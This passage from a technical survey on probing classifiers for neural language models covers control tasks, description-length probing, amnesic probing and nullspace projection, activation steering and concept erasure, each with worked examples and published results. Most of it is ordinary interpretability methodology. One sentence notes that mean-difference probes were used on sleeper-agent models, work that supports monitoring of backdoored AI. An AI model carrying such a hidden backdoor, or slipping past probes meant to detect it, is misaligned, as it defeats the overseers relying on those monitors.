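The method is still used for properties of single words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds the same control for part-of-speech probes by giving each distinct word in its dataset a random tag. Selectivity matters little when a probe is used for a task, since a part-of-speech tagger only has to be accurate on the text it will tag.

### Description length and untrained models

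A probe that memorizes needs more examples, or more complicated weights, than one that finds a simple pattern. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) turns this into a measurement. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they both had a trained probe that gives probability p to the correct label, sending that label would take −log₂ p bits, so a good probe would make the message short. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message also has to include the bits he needs to get it.

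In the **online code**, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of t₁ labels without any model, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

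where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. With 1,000 labels of two kinds, suppose a probe learns the rule from the first 10 labels and then gives each correct label a probability of 0.99. The cost is 10 bits plus 990 × 0.0145, or about 24 bits. If the probe needs 500 labels before it reaches the same confidence, and guesses until then, the cost is about 507 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate.

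The length of the **variational code** directly includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. It is the cross-entropy plus a penalty, KL(β‖α), for how far the distribution β over trained weights moves from a distribution α that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. Voita and Titov found that the two codes gave similar results.

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a nonlinear probe. At ELMo's lowest layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. One layer up, it took 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. Across ten configurations of the probe, accuracy at the lowest layer was higher on the random tags in eight, while description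 length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Another control keeps the labels and replaces the model with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman found probes for parts of speech scored almost as well on untrained networks as on trained ones, and that the gap widened when the probes had less training data. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced everything above them with random weights. Probes got 97.8% on parts of speech with the trained first layer and 95.7% with the random one. The random layer still did better than the word vectors alone (91.3%), because it mixes in information from neighbouring words. The difference between the trained and random layers was clearer with the online code, which needed 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one.

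An untrained baseline can show how much of a score is due to training. Description length can show how much effort a probe needs to extract a property, which is one answer to Pimentel and colleagues' call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. A short online code also means that a monitor for the property would need few labelled examples. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the same two codes for description-length probes. Neither control tests whether the model uses the property. Description length and use may be related, since Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues that found a correlation between how short a property's description is and how likely the property is to guide a model's predictions.

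### Properties that could not help the model

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes would find a property that the model did not need for its task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a model choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally many pairs from the full dataset. They then probed both sets of models for tense, using sentences of both tenses. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The probe's training and test sets used different target words, so memorizing words would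 not help.

The table gives the probe accuracies for one of their four network types. Guessing would get 50%. Most of their models started from GloVe word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large amount of text, but some learned word vectors from scratch.

| Property | GloVe, property varied (%) | GloVe, property constant (%) | From scratch, varied (%) | From scratch, constant (%) |
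|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant made almost no difference. Across all four network types with GloVe vectors, the largest drop was 2.6 points. Most of the tense information came from the word vectors, and the models had retained it. A researcher who probed only the ordinary model might have concluded that inference requires tracking tense.

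The properties were not perfectly constant. Ravichander and colleagues labelled the sentences automatically, with rules that agreed with an existing benchmark's labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so the data probably still included some present-tense sentences. They avoided this problem in an artificial task, where two strings matched if they began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, so that it carried no information about the answer. The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe could still detect whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

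They also tried to make the network discard the c by training it against a second classifier, which was trained to detect the letter. That classifier ended at or below chance, but a new probe then detected the c with 94.5% to 100% accuracy. One classifier's failure is therefore poor evidence that the network has discarded a property.

These experiments show that a probe can score high on a property the model does not need. They don't show how often this happens or whether a model uses a property that could help it. Ravichander and colleagues limit their criticism to the diagnostic use of probes. They note that if someone later applies the sentence representations to another task, it helps to know what information they contain, however it got there.

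### Iterative nullspace projection

The most direct test of use is to remove a property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for this kind of removal, mainly with the aim of making classifiers fairer. For a property with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations h. Call its weight vector w.
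2. Subtract from every activation vector its component along w: h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w. Now w·h′ = 0 for every input, so the classifier gives the same output for all of them.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the altered activations and remove its direction in the same way.
4. Stop when a new classifier can do no better than always guessing the most common label.

The vectors for which w·h = 0 form the nullspace of w, which gives the method its name. With k labels, the classifier has k weight vectors, so each round can remove up to k directions.

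In a test on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier initially distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear classifier still reached 85.0%. INLP removes information that linear probes can read, but it can leave much that nonlinear classifiers can still use, as the exclusive-or case shows.

INLP also removes more than it has to. Suppose two activations both average 1 higher when the property is present, but the second is noisier, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. The best linear classifier relies mostly on the first, with w proportional to (4, 1). Removing that direction leaves only (1, −4), along which the averages with and without the property still differ, so INLP needs a second round, which leaves nothing. Removing (1, 1), the direction connecting the two averages, takes only one projection,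 because the averages are equal along the remaining direction, (1, −1).

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this approach and found that a single projection based on the group averages made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did, while disturbing the relations between other words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) raises the related problem that every round of INLP shrinks the activations. It proposes using the gradients of a nonlinear probe instead, so that nonlinear information can be removed too.

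### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find which properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed a property from the activations of BERT's last layer, passed the result to the part of the model that outputs a word, and measured how often the output was still correct. Removing any directions could do damage, so they also tested removing the same number of random ones. They counted a property as used only if removing it reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did.

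The table shows results when the word to be predicted is visible in the input, so BERT mostly has to reproduce it. BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal (%) | Word accuracy, INLP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
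| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing parts of speech did much more damage than random removal. Elazar and colleagues then gave the model the correct tags as additional inputs and retrained its output stage. This restored the lost accuracy for the 12 part-of-speech tags, which is good evidence that the missing tags explain the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP must have removed other information too. This is unsurprising, since it deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

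Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as it was when BERT was trained to predict words. Removing the 12 tags reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal reduced it to 54.6%. The effect was largest for grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In 12,700 places where the correct word was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards. These errors are what one would expect if a model lost part-of-speech information, and Harding requires such a fit as part of the evidence of use. For grammatical relations, INLP and random removal both reduced accuracy to 4.67%, so by the study's own criterion this version provides no evidence that BERT uses them.

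Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance for word prediction (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to support this, because a rank correlation over six pairs has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Raw accuracy is also a poor way to compare properties whose most common labels differ so much in frequency. If probing success is measured as the gain over always guessing the most common label, its rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy is 0.77, which isn't significant either. The loss also depends partly on how many directions INLP removed, so Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing than the correlation, because one clear case is enough to show that a decodable property can be unimportant to the computation that follows.

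That result covers only the last layer, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier and no longer needed them by then. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, with the target word hidden, removing them from the middle layers did the most harm. A small effect in an early layer can also mislead, because later layers may reconstruct the missing information. With the target word visible, removing the 12 tags from any of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy in later layers by only 6 to 13 points.

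A large effect can be misleading because INLP removes so many directions. By the argument about group averages, removing 11 directions is enough to make the averages for 12 tags equal, but INLP removed 264. The random control removes the same number of directions, but the activations may vary less along them than along INLP's. If so, part of the damage from INLP may have nothing to do with parts of speech. Giving back the correct tags only partly addresses this problem, because retraining can also compensate for other losses, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge.

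### Correcting a property instead of removing it

Two years earlier, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) intervened in the opposite way in *Under the Hood* and reached a much more favourable view of probes. They tested whether an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, made verbs agree with their subjects. Agreement is difficult in sentences like "The average of estimates of economists puts…", where plural nouns come between the singular subject and its verb. On 41 sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, the model ranked the correct verb form above the incorrect one 78.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% on nonsensical versions of the same sentences.

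Researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. Averaged over positions in the sentence, a probe on the upper layer's memory was right 91% of the time when the model later chose the correct verb and 65% of the time when it chose the wrong one. When they trained a separate probe for each position, accuracy on the failed sentences was already lower at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. The model therefore seemed to store the subject's number badly from the start.

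This finding told them where to intervene. After the model had read the subject, they adjusted its activations to reduce the probes' error, using the gradient of each probe's loss. For a linear probe with output p and correct label z, that gradient is (p − z)w, so a step of size η changes the activations to

h′ = h − η(p − z)w.

If the subject is plural (z = 1) and the probe gives this a probability of 0.2, the step adds 0.8η times w. If the probe already gives the correct answer a probability near 1, the step changes almost nothing. The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Giulianelli and colleagues report a large increase in its accuracy on the verb.

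The improvement is strong evidence that the later computation responds to the direction the probe found, because arbitrary disturbances would be unlikely to make a model more accurate. It does not prove that the unaltered model relies on that direction, since a push along w might work by resembling some other signal for plural subjects. The set of 41 sentences is also small, so each one accounts for 2.4 percentage points.

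### Why the two studies disagree

Elazar and colleagues concluded that we can learn little from probing results about what a model uses, whereas Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes are the best way to see how it represents language. The two groups disagree mostly because they tested different things.

Giulianelli and colleagues studied the subject's number, which a model needs to know to pick the right verb form. They measured the effect only on that verb, in sentences where the model often failed, so there was room for improvement. Elazar and colleagues included properties that the output stage may not need, and averaged the effect over all kinds of words. In their main experiment, they also intervened at the last layer, when the model had almost finished its computation, while Giulianelli and colleagues intervened when the model still had most of the sentence to process.

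Adding a signal also tests something different from deleting one. Adding it tests whether the model can respond to it, and deleting it tests whether the model can work without it. A model with two copies of the subject's grammatical number might respond when researchers change one copy but perform just as well when they delete it, and both results would be correct. The studies agree where they are most alike, in testing grammatical information that the output clearly depends on. Removing information about parts of speech hurt BERT's performance, and correcting information about number improved the LSTM's. Neither result supports a general rule about whether models use what probes find.

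Giulianelli and colleagues also give one of the clearer examples of a diagnosis that served a later task, because they located the failure with probes and then used the same probes to repair it. But their correction requires the right label for each sentence, which somebody would have to supply in practice.

### Controls for large language models

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that cataloguing decodable properties was most common in 2016–2019, and that it is still important to ask what such findings justify. Some details of the older experiments don't apply to large language models. Most current models predict the next token without having it as input, so BERT's results with the target word visible have no close counterpart. The results with the word hidden are more relevant, and those were weaker for grammatical relations.

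Many researchers now use the difference between average activations as a probe's direction, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did for sleeper agents, and apply it to other data without further training. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) observes that this changes the old worry about powerful probes, because these probes have no hidden layer to enlarge and their direction does not come from the data used to score it. The paper still argues that work on such directions lacks the discipline of the earlier probing literature. It runs one control that recomputes the direction after shuffling the labels and another that replaces it with a random direction.

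The two controls differed more in their spread than in their average, so the paper compares each score with the spread of the relevant control. Suppose a direction gets an AUROC of 0.70 and both controls average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for shuffled labels and 0.10 for random directions. The score is then ten standard deviations above the shuffled-label average but only two above the random-direction average. If the random-direction scores follow a bell curve, about one random direction in forty would do as well.

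## Experiments that change a model along a probe's direction

Giulianelli and colleagues needed the correct label for every sentence they repaired. Most later work makes the same change to every input, so it needs labels only to find the direction. Its aim is usually practical, such as making a chatbot more truthful or stopping a classifier from using gender.

### Steering and erasure in two dimensions

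**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction w to the activations:

h′ = h + αw,

where α sets the strength. **Erasure** projects the direction out:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·w / w·w) w,

where μ is the average activation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies both operations to the language a model writes in. Measuring from μ means that every input ends up with the average value along w, which disturbs the model less than setting it to zero would.

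Suppose a layer has only two activations. A true statement adds 1 to the first activation, and a false one subtracts 1. An unrelated feature, whether the statement is about a city, adds 0.5 to both activations or subtracts 0.5 from both. The activations then average (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference between the averages is (2, 0).

| Statement | Activations | Steered by (2, 0) | With (1, 0) erased |
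|---|---|---|---|
| True, city | (1.5, 0.5) | (3.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| True, no city | (0.5, −0.5) | (2.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| False, city | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| False, no city | (−1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |

Steering gives the false statements exactly the activations that true ones had. Erasure gives true and false statements identical activations, but the city feature can still be read from the second activation.

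### Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used steering to make LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, more truthful. They made 5,918 labelled question–answer pairs from the true and false answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. On these pairs they trained a separate linear probe for each attention head (one of the parallel components in each layer that move information between tokens). Many of these probes did no better than chance, and the best was 83.3% accurate. They picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and added ασθ to the output of each of those heads for every token the model wrote, where θ is a direction for truth, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is a strength chosen by trial.

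In the best-known result, the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model that always answered "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful. For Vicuna, another such version, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Vicuna also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its cross-entropy rising from 2.63 to 3.36. The shift adds almost no computation because it is a constant that developers can build into the model's weights.

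When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt improved the unmodified LLaMA's combined score more than steering did. Steering raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%, worked examples raised it to 49.5%, and using both raised it to 51.4%. Steering along the directions found on TruthfulQA also helped a little on other tests. For example, it raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 35.7% to 40.2%.

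Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the direction θ, tuning the strength separately for each. The combined score was 34.8% with the probe's own weights, 42.3% with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, and 31.2% with a random direction. They therefore used the difference in averages in their other experiments. The probes' scores were useful for choosing the heads, but their weights were not the best directions for steering. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the difference in averages also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more than the probe weights did.

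### Why equally accurate directions can have unequal effects

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a geometric reason for this gap. In the two-dimensional example, the direction (1, 0) separates true from false statements perfectly. So does (1, −1), which cancels the city feature by subtracting the second activation from the first. When two groups are separable, logistic regression without a penalty on its weights converges to the direction that separates them by the widest margin. The margin is 1 along (1, 0) and about 1.41 along (1, −1), so the probe converges to (1, −1) even though truth affects only the first activation.

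To compare the two directions fairly, Marks and Tegmark scale each one so that adding it to the average false statement raises the score from that direction's own probe to the average true statement's score. In the example, this gives (1, −1) and (2, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the average false statement produces (0, −1). If the later layers use only the first activation, the statement has moved halfway from false to true. If they use the sum of the two activations, nothing has changed, because the sum is still −1. Adding (2, 0) produces the average true statement, so it covers the whole distance on average for any linear readout. The probe direction, (1, −1), does as well only if the later layers subtract one activation from the other, as the probe does. Both directions are 100% accurate, so we can't tell from accuracy how the later layers use the activations.

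Marks and Tegmark tested this on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models. They first swapped activations between prompts to find where a change would affect whether the model labelled a statement true or false, and chose positions at the end of the statement. They found directions at those positions using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then shifted the activations along each direction while the models labelled Spanish–English translations as true or false. The table gives the resulting change as a fraction of the normal difference between true and false statements, so 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

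| Training text | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
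| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes trained on factual statements classified the translations about equally well, but on the smaller model, the difference in averages had up to six times the effect of the logistic regression direction. On the larger model their effects were much closer, and logistic regression was sometimes slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false. The difference in effect therefore varies a lot between models, even within one family.

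### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering separately on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma-2 models from Google, with 144 training examples per concept. They measured detection by AUROC on new text, including difficult cases in which a related word appears in a different sense. To test steering, they shifted the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A second language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

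| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to split activations into many features. Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it.

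The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the sparse autoencoder's features, which were poor detectors. When Wu and colleagues used labelled data to pick the feature that detected each concept best, detection improved greatly and steering got slightly worse. Across the eight methods that both read and change activations, the rank correlation between detection and steering was only 0.29, which is far from significant. AUROC was therefore of little use for choosing a control direction on this benchmark. Writing a prompt was the best way to control the model, and using word counts to detect these concepts would have lost less than 0.03 of AUROC.

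Later work has improved some of these scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that Wu and colleagues underrated sparse autoencoders. They labelled features by matching them with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only those that also passed a test predicting their effect on the output. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, so better labels probably don't account for all of the improvement. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports a contrary result from only ten AxBench concepts, in which the ranking of methods on steering matched their ranking on detection.

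### Searching between the two directions

Comparing a probe with a difference in averages tests only two directions, and one may win because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, address both problems. They define a continuous family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. A small λ gives a direction that separates the classes well by avoiding noisy activations, and a large λ gives Δμ itself. In the two-dimensional example, λ near 0 gives (1, −1), λ = 0.5 gives (3, −1), and a very large λ gives (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

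They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages (Δμ) than the best direction for detection was. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27% to 56% more strongly than Δμ, but much or all of this gain disappeared when they used matching texts for detection and steering. It seems well established that detection and steering work best along different directions for these concepts, at least within this family, but the exact best direction for steering remains uncertain.

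The difference in averages doesn't always work, though. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model questions about real and invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe told real from invented with an AUROC of 1. Steering along the difference in averages made the model refuse less and invent more answers. Steering along another direction, built from the output weights for cautious opening words, reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. For the choice between plain JSON and JSON wrapped in code formatting, however, a single direction both detected the format and changed it on every query. In each of four models, the direction for detecting invented entities was nearly at right angles to the direction for producing refusals. Although the main steering experiments used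 only the one small model and at most a few hundred questions, they show that a probe's AUROC of 1 doesn't guarantee control over the model's behavior.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies conflicting instructions. The direction with the strongest linear separation was a difference in averages corrected for the covariance of the activations, much like the small-λ end of Sadeghi and Becker's family. Steering along it had a success rate of 0.156, compared with 0.530 for the average of four logistic-regression probes, each trained on a different conflict. The paper also had to exclude broken text from its measurements. One direction appeared to succeed 27.6% of the time, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

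*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers a more direct remedy. It finds the directions in which changes have the largest effect on later layers, then trains probes that can use only those directions. The median improvement in steering was 118% for Gemma and 17% for Llama, with two other models falling in between. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, so ordinary probes got some of their accuracy from directions that barely affect later layers.

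Steering can be useful even when it only partly works. Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards "unknown" on factual questions. This raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points among wrong answers that the models had given inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points among those they had given consistently. Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

### What steering reveals about the unmodified model

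If pushing a model's activations along a direction changes the output and pushing them along random directions doesn't, the later layers respond to that direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports this control for a direction related to correct answers. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than one point each for a random direction and one at right angles to the learned direction.

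Even if steering along a direction changes the output, the model may not use that direction on ordinary text. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes max(0, s − 2), where s is the first activation in the two-dimensional example. Because s is never above 1.5, the unit always outputs 0 and doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Steering by (2, 0) raises s to 3.5 and 2.5 for the true statements, which activates the unit. Any resulting change in the output would come from a mechanism that never operates in the unmodified model. Keeping the shift within the natural range, as Marks and Tegmark tried to do, reduces this risk.

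A direction can also steer a model well when it is labelled with the wrong concept. In the last two rows of Marks and Tegmark's table, the training text contained no factual claims, only passages that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. Probes trained on it did worse than chance at detecting truth on some datasets. Yet on the smaller model, the difference-in-means direction from this text had a far larger effect on truth labels than the logistic-regression direction from factual claims about cities. This is probably because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the translations, so a push towards "probable" looks like a push towards "true". Marks and Tegmark's better evidence for a truth direction comes from training on negated statements as well as affirmative ones, because truth and probability correlate at −0.63 for negated city statements.

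Li and colleagues suggest that models may represent how likely something is to be true even while writing falsehoods. Steering doubled the share of truthful answers that Alpaca wrote, which fits this idea. But Alpaca's accuracy at ranking a true answer above false ones rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. If steering mainly brought out knowledge that the model already had, we would expect ranking accuracy to rise more.

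A failure to steer is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues that the effect of adding a difference in average activations depends on how that direction maps onto the model's output words, and that the method fails when a concept is present only in nonlinear form. In the exclusive-or case, the extreme example, the average activations are (0.5, 0.5) whether z is 0 or 1, so the difference is zero and there is no direction to add.

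### Removing demographic information

Erasure can be used to make classifiers fairer. Developers of a system that predicts people's professions from their biographies may not want it to rely on gender, so they can try to erase gender from the activations before passing them to the classifier. This was the main purpose of iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can go wrong even under ideal conditions. Suppose that one activation, m, encodes only profession and another, g, encodes only gender. Four people have the following activations (m, g):

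- a woman engineer: (1, 1)
- a woman nurse: (−1, 3)
- a man who is a nurse: (−1, −1)
- a man who is an engineer: (1, −3)

g alone is enough to identify everyone's gender, and half the people of each gender are engineers. But the two people closest to the boundary between the genders, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), also differ in profession. A probe that maximizes the gap between women and men therefore uses m as well as g. Its direction is (1, 1), which widens the gap from 2 to about 2.83.

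Projecting out (1, 1) replaces m with (m − g)/2. Suppose another woman engineer has activations (1, 2). Her profession activation changes from 1 to −0.5, so a classifier that uses its sign now labels her a nurse. For the man who is an engineer, it changes from 1 to 2, and he keeps his label. The classifier did not depend on gender before the projection, and the attempt to remove gender made it unfair.

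Kumar and colleagues looked for the same failure in real data. They trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a sensitive attribute, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then applied INLP to remove the attribute. An ideal method would not have changed these classifiers. In one set of tweets, the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user and the attribute was the author's gender; in another, the task was to predict sentiment and the attribute was race. Whenever the attribute and the task label were correlated in the data given to INLP, task accuracy eventually dropped below 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

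Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task where the concept to remove was sentence length, the classifier had come to rely more on length by the time its accuracy began to fall. Adversarial training, in which the network is trained to do its task and to make a probe fail, did little better. It did not significantly reduce the classifier's reliance on the author's gender or race in either set of tweets.

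The result also weakens the evidence from amnesic probing. A drop in performance after INLP can come from damage to correlated features, and removing random directions would not reveal this, because random directions aren't specially related to those features. Kumar and colleagues' proof assumes separate activations for the two properties and a probe that maximizes the margin between classes, so it doesn't show that every probe fails this badly. But they find the same pattern in experiments without these assumptions.

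### Later erasure methods

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, avoid training a probe altogether. Their method calculates the smallest change to the activations, in the least-squares sense, that leaves no covariance with the concept. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − (u·(h − μ) / u·Δμ) Δμ, with u = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is now the covariance of all the activations. The direction u is a linear probe that allows for noise. LEACE uses it only to decide how much to subtract, and subtracts along the difference in averages.

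For the four people above, the average woman is (0, 2) and the average man is (0, −2), so Δμ = (0, 4), and u is proportional to (1, 1), the same slanted direction as before. The formula turns (m, g) into (m, −m). This leaves profession unchanged and makes gender unreadable, because each gender now has one person at (1, −1) and one at (−1, 1). The woman engineer at (1, 2) moves to (1, −1) and remains an engineer. In this example, subtracting along the probe's direction caused the damage, and subtracting along the difference in averages avoids it.

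LEACE cannot avoid changing information that the task needs when profession and gender are correlated overall. The average activations for each gender then differ in profession too, and LEACE makes those averages equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, which also requires the covariance between the activations and the task label to stay the same. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another approach, RLACE, which trains a linear predictor of the concept against a projection optimized to make its predictions fail.

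Equal averages prevent a linear classifier from achieving a lower expected loss than a constant guess, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other. Suppose everyone in one group has a value of 1, while in the other group nine people in ten have 0 and the tenth has 10. Both averages are 1, but the AUROC is 0.9. Averages that are equal overall can also differ among engineers or among nurses, so a developer who cares about fairness within each profession has to equalize them within each one. And if most engineers in the data are men, a perfectly accurate profession classifier will reveal something about gender, whatever method its developers use.

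## Whether probe scores predict later performance or improve model design

Steering and erasure use a probe's direction, but developers can also use its score alone to choose among models, layers or checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). This saves time if candidates with higher probe scores also do better at the later task. The scores could also lead to better models if developers could learn from them what to change.

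### Sentence encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, compared more than 40 ways of turning a sentence into a single vector. They trained probes for ten properties, including the sentence's length, the tense of its main verb and which of 1,000 words it contained. In one of the harder tests, the probe had to detect whether a noun or verb had been replaced with an unlikely one, such as "ploy" with "spoonful". They calculated the rank correlation between each probe score and performance on later tasks, such as classifying sentiment and detecting paraphrases.

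The word-content score correlated positively with performance on every later task. The sentence-length score correlated negatively with performance on most of them, as did the scores for whether the subject and object were singular or plural on several sentiment and similarity tasks. A high probe score can therefore predict better or worse performance, depending on the property and the task.

Conneau and colleagues suggest that performance on the later tasks depends mostly on information about which words are in a sentence. That is plausible, but the correlations can't show that embeddings performed better because they captured this information better. The embeddings also came largely from three network designs trained in the same eight ways, so they provide much less evidence than 40 independent models would.

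The table shows some of the scores for one of these designs, an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions. The last column is the average of all ten probe scores.

| Training | Word content (%) | Swapped word (%) | Average of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing parse trees | 10.3 | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| English–French translation | 58.3 | 73.2 | 76.3 |
| None (random weights) | 88.8 | 73.3 | 74.9 |
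| Natural language inference | 87.3 | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| Reproducing the sentence | 17.5 | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| Predicting the next sentence | 35.7 | 73.6 | 69.3 |

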